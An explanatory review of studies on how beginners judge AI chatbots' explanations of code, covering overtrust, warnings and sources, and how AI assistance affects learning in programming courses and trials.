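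Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

Some assertions came with a comment that explained them in plain language. These comments did not help overall, even when they were accurate. Comments that left out part of the assertion made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). People were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with none, though this difference may be due to chance. An incomplete explanation may therefore make readers feel they understand the code without helping them judge it.

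People who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the mistake took 123. Every incorrect assertion failed on at least one valid input, so a single well-chosen run would have exposed it. In a follow-up, ten more programmers talked through their reasoning. They often worked through an input that made the assertion fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion. They less often tried to break an assertion that looked right, which is the more useful test of a convincing explanation.

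### Noticing a conflict but trusting the chatbot

Students can see that an explanation doesn't fit their code and still not conclude that it is wrong. This seems to have happened to a first-year group in *Give me the code* that argued with ChatGPT about duplicated code. The group could not find any duplication, and there was none. The students attended Lusófona University in Portugal in the 2022/23 school year and probably used GPT-3.5.

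The students asked ChatGPT whether it was sure and whether it meant a different piece of code they had shown it earlier. According to the researchers, they couldn't conceive that ChatGPT was wrong, so they kept asking for more information. They had already done the hard part by comparing the claim with the code. It would have been more productive to ask ChatGPT to quote the two passages that were supposed to be the same, because the students could have checked the quotes against their own file.

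Students can also excuse a chatbot's mistake after they notice it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes computer science students who had to explain code in words to an AI tutor. One student wrote that a function copies a list and removes everything except text, when it actually removes the text. The tutor accepted the answer, and the student discovered the mistake only when the tutor later gave model answers. The student called the tutor's error "expected" and guessed that AI "doesn't remember a lot".

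Other students in the study also tended to explain away a tutor's mistakes or play them down, especially if the tutor admitted the mistake and corrected it. They thought less of the tutor afterwards, and they reacted to human and AI tutors in much the same way. This tolerance is harmless if the tutor eventually gives the correct answer. An ordinary chatbot may never give it, and the student would then keep a false idea that the chatbot had presented as correct.

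### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with the help of replies from a fictional AI. The questions were about general facts, not code, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

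The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Some gave the correct answer and others a wrong one. A reply could also include an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched the reply's.

| The reply contained | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
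| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the reply contained only the answer, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a trial got wrong, so the wrong answer often matched what participants already believed. A beginner who thinks that `new = scores` makes a copy may likewise agree with a chatbot that says it does.

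Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that earlier research on AI advice also found that even incorrect explanations make people rely on it more. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but when a reply included sources, people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link that a chatbot supplies.

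Caution also led people to reject correct answers, about a third of them when the reply contained only the answer and about a fifth when it included an explanation. In their comments, 28 participants said they had gone against the AI's answer because it came without an explanation, and 29 because it came without sources. They treated missing support as a sign that the answer was wrong, but this experiment left out support for correct answers as often as for wrong ones.

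People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in ChatGPT's replies rather than adding them, so other features of those three replies may have made people suspicious.

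A chatbot can link to Python's documentation when a student asks about a concept, and a student who asks about their own program can check the explanation by running the program. In either case, students can also look for contradictions. Hellas and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes did not match the code beside them. A careful beginner might notice such a mismatch without knowing whether the explanation or the code was right.

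### Warnings, uncertainty and shorter replies

Developers can also change how the chatbot presents its answers. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the statistics experiment that tested shorter replies and replies that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because there was less text to hide them, but did not lead learners to consult other resources more often.

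Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers warn that learners may stop using such a chatbot. Expressing the same uncertainty about every answer does not help learners tell the wrong ones from the right ones. A specific warning would be more useful, such as one that the chatbot was not shown `clean()`.

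Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a similar reminder in an upper-year database course in Canada in spring 2024. The 199 students answered a hard question on their own and could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, each of the tutor's replies ended with a reminder to check its accuracy.

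The tutor often gave poor advice on this question. When students revised their answers, their marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, yet their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Marks fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The reminders may have helped a little, but the test favoured them because the tutor's advice was often bad, so students who relied on it less were likely to do better. The experiment does not show whether the reminders would have led students to ignore good advice. Many students did not want to be responsible for checking. They preferred a tutor that somebody else had guaranteed was reliable, and several based their trust on the teacher's approval.

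In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The pupils solved equations in a program where a cartoon fox gave hints. Some were told that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others were only asked to read the hints carefully. The fox's hints followed fixed rules and contained no errors.

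Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 for the other pupils. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step, so there was no sign that the warning made pupils do worse by rejecting correct hints. It is unclear why they asked for more help from a source they had reason to doubt. They may have wanted to compare hints, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. The fox made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether warned pupils would have noticed one.

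### Writing an answer before reading one

Students may judge an AI's answer better if they have written their own first. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested a version of this idea with data science students, who wrote hints about incorrect solutions. One group worked without AI, another saw a hint from GPT straight away, and a third wrote a hint first and then revised it after seeing GPT's.

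About 45% of the hints from students without AI failed to identify any of the mistakes in the solution. The share was 25% for students who saw GPT's hint immediately and 12.5% for those who wrote their own first. About half of this last group improved their hint after reading GPT's. The mistakes were in the solutions, not in GPT's hints, so the experiment does not directly measure whether students notice when an AI is wrong.

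Beginners could do something similar by writing down what they think a function does before they ask a chatbot, then testing any point where the two accounts differ. This would not help the student with `add_bonus`, whose account would probably include the same imaginary copy. That student would have to print the original list to discover the mistake.

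## Effects on learning

A student can get a correct explanation from a chatbot, believe it, fix the program and still learn very little. Findings about chatbots and learning often seem to conflict because researchers have measured different outcomes. The table distinguishes three of these outcomes, using the example of `count_passes`, the function that stops after the first score because its `return` is inside the loop.

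| Outcome | What the student achieves | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | The repaired function passes the course's tests | Marks for the code, or time taken |
| Understanding it | The student can say why the old version stopped after one score | Questions about the code soon afterwards |
| Coping later without help | A week later, the student writes a function that counts long words and puts `return` in the right place | New problems, or an exam without AI |

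Teachers assign exercises such as writing a function that counts passes so that students will understand loops and be able to write one later. The finished function matters mainly as evidence that they have learned this. Offloading the exercise to a chatbot weakens that evidence, because the chatbot can finish it while the student understands nothing.

### ChatGPT or a web search

In one recent experiment, students using ChatGPT wrote better programs than students using web search but remembered less about their programs. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied first-year computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first programming course. They randomly assigned the students, balancing the groups by gender, to use either ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features switched off.

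Each student had 30 minutes to complete three functions in C, each harder than the last, and software tested their code. The students then answered ten questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and some about details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which tool a student had used. The analysis included 55 of the 59 students who took part.

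| Measure | ChatGPT (29 students) | Web search (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| The same after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Average time on the three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

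Both groups forgot little in two days, and the difference in forgetting was not significant, so the gap in recall already existed by the end of the session. However, the second quiz is weak evidence about long-term memory, because the students had already practised on the same ten questions, and recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it.

The students with ChatGPT also had less time to learn the material, since the others worked about 50% longer. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for the difference, because the tool itself caused it. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of thinking less from the effect of spending less time. This matters to teachers because, if time is the cause, a student who spent the saved eight minutes on another exercise might catch up.

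The students' reports suggest that effort played some part. On a nine-point scale, the two groups rated the first task as equally demanding. Both groups noticed that the tasks were getting harder, but by the last task reported effort had risen by about one point among the ChatGPT users and by more than two among the others. Eye and heart-rate sensors showed no significant difference between the groups, but much of the sensor data was unusable.

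Some of the gap in recall may reflect who typed the code. People who write a line themselves have an advantage when asked to reproduce it, and the overall score combines such questions with questions about concepts.

In the ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the instructions or the starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Straight afterwards, 15 students in the group could not accurately recall a line of their code, and 14 could. Bergh and Vassar do not connect the two counts, so the students who pasted may not be the ones who could not recall their code.

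One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and reply only with questions or hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time before the third task. The analysis excludes this student and two from the other group who also did not reach the third task.

Other studies have had more favorable results. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which beginners learning Python with AI wrote better code than those without it and remembered about as much, both immediately and a week later. They also cite one in which students with ChatGPT outscored a control group on computational thinking. A meta-analysis of AI tools in programming education found that students with AI finished faster and got higher marks but did not learn significantly more. Studies therefore do not consistently find harm to recall, but the evidence that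 AI helps students finish tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it helps them learn from those tasks.

### Developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial at Anthropic, found a similar gap among people who were not beginners. The trial recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program switch to other jobs while it waits for something such as a download.

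The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other group worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The researchers had told them about the quiz but also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

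The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on the debugging questions. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts, which used up much of the time the assistant saved. The group without AI ran into more errors, including errors specific to Trio, and Anthropic suggests that resolving them on their own improved their debugging.

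Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
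| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The developers who asked for explanations did far better than those who delegated. Those who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, so understanding did not have to take much time. The slowest developers used the assistant for debugging, one of the most common things beginners ask a chatbot to do, and had the lowest scores.

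### Chosen or assigned

Shen and Tamkin assigned some developers an assistant and others none, but those with the assistant chose how to use it. The trial is good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores, but much weaker evidence that asking for explanations raises them. Shen and Tamkin write in their abstract that some patterns of use preserve learning, but in its own summary Anthropic draws no causal link between those patterns and learning.

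Weighted by size, the three patterns at the top of the table average 69%, close to the 67% average for developers without AI. This doesn't show that asking for explanations cancels the harm, because it compares the more successful half of one group with the whole of the other. The more successful half of the developers without AI must also have averaged above 67%.

Developers' understanding could also affect how they use a chatbot, rather than the other way around. A developer who already half understands asynchronous programming can ask a precise question about it, while one who does not understand it may only be able to paste an error and ask for a fix.

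An experiment outside programming shows how much such choices can matter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people on fractions and reading. In the second trial, some people practised fractions with GPT-5, which had the answers, and others practised alone. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. These are the shares that people solved in this final test:

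| Group | People | Solved in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Practised alone, by assignment | 277 | 77% |
| Had GPT-5 but reported not using it | 37 | 89% |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Used it mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |

The people who ignored GPT-5 had done much the same thing as those who practised alone, yet they scored 12 points higher. The most likely explanation is that they were different from the start, perhaps more able or more determined, although the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand. Those who asked GPT-5 for hints did no better than people who practised alone, but they too may have been different from the start.

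Overall, the people with GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in the first trial (20% against 11%). But that trial kept only people who had solved at least three practice problems, which weaker participants could do with GPT-5's help. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their later scores.

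According to *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), programming students who asked a model for explanations understood each topic better, while asking for solutions let students cover more material but understand it less. Similarly, Fowles and colleagues cite research in which students who used AI to explore concepts learned more than those who used it to generate code. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparisons are between students who chose to use AI differently, and those students may also have differed in other ways that affected their learning.

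The advice to ask for explanations instead of solutions is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but no trial has randomly assigned beginners to follow it. The closest attempt is a lesson on help-seeking that Valle Torre and colleagues gave Dutch pupils, but they did not assign pupils to it at random.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game like tic-tac-toe, except that each player places two symbols per turn. Half, chosen at random, received a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others received a chatbot that could not see their code, answered only questions about syntax, and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Most of the students were taking master's degrees or doctorates, and they had coded for 5.4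 years on average.

The researchers then tested understanding in two ways. Each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short snippets of it. Some questions were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what a snippet was for or what changing it would do. The student then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent.

The students with the agent built the first version faster and more accurately than students who wrote the code themselves, but they understood it less. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. It appeared even though the agent explained each edit in a summary and let students review the change.

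The agent users did not do much better on the extension, although they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, they found that the agent users did worse, and concluded that the agent gave students a better starting point but left them less able to build on it. This is plausible, but the agent had changed the quality they adjusted for. Bergh and Vassar avoided adjusting for time for that reason.

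Among students who used the limited chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better websites. Weaker and stronger students who used the agent built websites of similar quality and differed only in how well they answered questions about the code. A teacher who marked only the websites could easily have missed this difference.

Balepur and colleagues also sorted students' prompts to the agent by strategy. Many students used more than one, so the same student can appear in several rows.

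| What the prompts did | Students who used it | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the requirements into technical instructions | 9 | 74% |
| Reported faults for the agent to fix | 5 | 69% |
| Copied the requirements | 25 | 65% |
| Asked for an explanation of the project | 6 | 64% |

The students who asked for explanations did no better than those who copied the requirements, which does not fit the results from Anthropic. The paper's text ranks the copiers last, but its table puts the students who asked for explanations slightly below them. These six students sent only about seven such prompts in total, and some may have asked because they were already lost. A general request such as "First, explain the whole project" may also teach less than a specific question about a concept. With so few students, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that every request for an explanation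 will help.

The chatbot in the experiment worked more like a reference book than an ordinary chatbot, so these findings do not show that ordinary chatbots are better for learning than agents. It stopped students from pasting in the task and taking the answer, as 15 of Bergh and Vassar's students did with ChatGPT. Students in the experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

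In a smaller study, Rojas-Galeano had 20 undergraduates complete programming tasks with AI and then extend the programs without it. Many struggled even with simple extensions, according to *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026). One student wrote, "You think you understood how the code worked", but found otherwise when writing it alone. Since all 20 had used AI, the study does not show whether students who had written the first version alone would have found the extension easier.

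### Whether explanations help with errors

In all of these experiments, people could get code as well as explanations, so the results do not show the effect of explanations alone. Researchers can measure that effect by giving everyone the same program and varying only the text beside it. Studies that do this have mostly found small effects.

In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) asked 106 students in the second semester of a C course to repair six short programs. Each program came with either the compiler's error message, an explanation by GPT-4, or one written by a researcher. Every student saw all three kinds, on different programs.

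One program tried to define a constant with `#const`, which does not exist in C. The handwritten explanation identified the error in one sentence and gave the corrected line, which begins with `#define`. GPT-4 repeated the compiler's message, explained the rules in two paragraphs and printed the whole corrected program. Both explanations were correct and suggested equivalent fixes.

The table compares the median repair times with those for the compiler's message. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

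| Fault in the program | With GPT-4's explanation | With the handwritten explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `#const` in place of `#define` | 5 seconds faster | 44 seconds faster* |
| A reserved word as a variable name | 29 seconds faster* | 63 seconds faster* |
| A missing parameter | 15 seconds slower* | 1 second faster |
| A missing curly bracket | 51 seconds faster | 122 seconds faster* |
| A change to a constant | 6 seconds faster | 53 seconds faster* |

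On the sixth program, which reversed the two sides of an assignment, the kind of message made no significant difference. Across the six programs, GPT-4's explanations worked better than the compiler's messages on one and worse on another. The handwritten explanations worked better than the compiler's messages on four. They also worked better than GPT-4's on four, although the paper's conclusion gives five.

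Santos and Becker found no major errors in GPT-4's explanations, so accuracy can't explain the result. The explanations' length probably contributed. They also appeared below the original compiler message, so some students may have stopped reading before reaching them. The comparison slightly favoured the handwritten explanations, because the researcher who wrote them had also prepared the faulty programs.

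On a five-point scale, students rated GPT-4's explanations 0.69 points higher than the compiler's messages, and the handwritten explanations 1.27 points higher than the compiler's messages. They gave up on ten programs with the compiler's message, three with GPT-4's explanation and none with the handwritten one, although these numbers are too small to be significant. The study measured how quickly students finished, not what they learned. Copying GPT-4's corrected program would have counted as a fast repair, while a student who spent longer working out the rule might have remembered it better.

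In the later experiment by Moraru and colleagues, rewritten Python messages also did not significantly increase repairs, but the results do not rule out a gain. People repaired 60% of the programs with Python's own message, 71% with the brief version and 73% with the fuller one.

The less proficient participants, who are closer to beginners, showed no clear pattern (46%, 54% and 42%). Among the more proficient, the rates were 68%, 82% and 90%. The fuller explanation may have helped mainly people who knew enough to use it, but each group had only 12 or 13 less proficient participants.

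The rewritten messages looked most useful where Python's own message pointed to the wrong line. In that case, three of nine people repaired the program with the original message, compared with 11 of 17 with a rewritten one. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study in which messages written by GPT reduced repeated runs and extra attempts during real Python work. Explanations may save beginners some effort when the original message is misleading, even if they add little when it is adequate.

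### Three explanations of the same code

Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, tested whether the content of an explanation affects understanding. They gave 971 first-year students in an engineering course two short C programs with explanations by GPT-4o. The first program added up a list of numbers using recursion:

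```c
int sumArray(int arr[], int n) {
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    return arr[n - 1] + sumArray(arr, n - 1);
}
```

The function adds the last number to the sum of all the numbers before it, which it finds by calling itself on a shorter list. Some students saw three general explanations, all produced by the same prompt. Others saw one explanation of what the function does, one of the concept of recursion and one of the program's goal. The researchers assigned the kind of explanation at random. The students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about each program.

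| Open question about | Correct after varied explanations | Correct after general explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a list | 47.9% | 40.2% |
| Changing a piece of text at random | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Counting a character | 70.1% | 62.4% |

The varied explanations had an advantage of about eight percentage points in all three results, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). The results are also not fully independent, because the same students answered questions about two programs. Both groups got at least 87% of the multiple-choice questions right, which left little room for either kind of explanation to do better. Students found the two kinds about equally helpful.

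Varied explanations plausibly help students a little, and a student can easily get them by asking a chatbot separately what the code does, which concept it uses and what it is for. But every student in the experiment saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they learned more than they would have from the code alone. Even with correct explanations to read, more than half of the students gave a wrong answer to the open question about the first program, which asked them to compare recursion with a loop. Answering it required more than repeating an explanation.

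### Chatbots over a whole course

Short experiments may miss benefits or harms that build up over months. The results from whole courses are mixed. Lepp found no measurable learning gain from students' own use of AI in the Estonian course, where they could use it for coursework but not in tests. The field study in *AI Meets the Classroom* covered two programming courses and found a lasting negative effect on learning, though the researchers could observe only requests for solutions.

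Other teachers have allowed AI without apparent harm. Chung let students in an upper-level class use AI on programming assignments, then gave them written quizzes on each assignment without AI. Their mastery of the course did not seem to suffer, but the sample was small, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Fowles and colleagues cite an introductory course built around AI tools whose students traced and explained code as well as students in a traditional course. In both cases, the teachers redesigned the course as well as allowing AI, so the results do not show the effect of chatbot access alone.

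In the largest trial, pupils at ten high schools in Taipei used a chatbot during a five-month Python course in 2025. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues analysed the results of 770 pupils. The chatbot had instructions to withhold answers until a pupil had made a substantial effort, and the website blocked copying and pasting. Pupils had to solve each practice problem before moving on to the next.

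All the pupils had the same chatbot and lessons. The researchers randomly assigned half to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the rest, software chose the difficulty of each new problem based on the pupil's earlier attempts, edits and conversations with the chatbot. At the end, everyone took a written exam in person, without digital devices.

Pupils given the personalised sequence of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while pupils with previous Python experience gained almost nothing. The exam is good evidence of how well pupils cope without help, but it does not show that chatbots improve learning, because every group used one. It does show that the choice of problems can affect scores when the chatbot stays the same.

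Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to as much as six to nine months of extra schooling. That conversion assumes pupils normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, and a different assumption would change the figure considerably. Angel Chung, the doctoral student who invented the tutor, told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

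The trial also produced randomised evidence about how pupils use a chatbot. A model rated their conversations, scoring requests for explanations and step-by-step debugging above requests for answers. Pupils with the personalised sequence got higher ratings, although nobody had taught them to ask differently. Perhaps pupils have more reason to ask why something works when a problem is hard but manageable, and ask for the answer when it is far too hard.

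The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues attribute almost all of the exam gain to this extra work. That explanation is less certain than the gain itself because they did not assign the time or the attempts. More motivated pupils might have worked longer and scored higher under either sequence.
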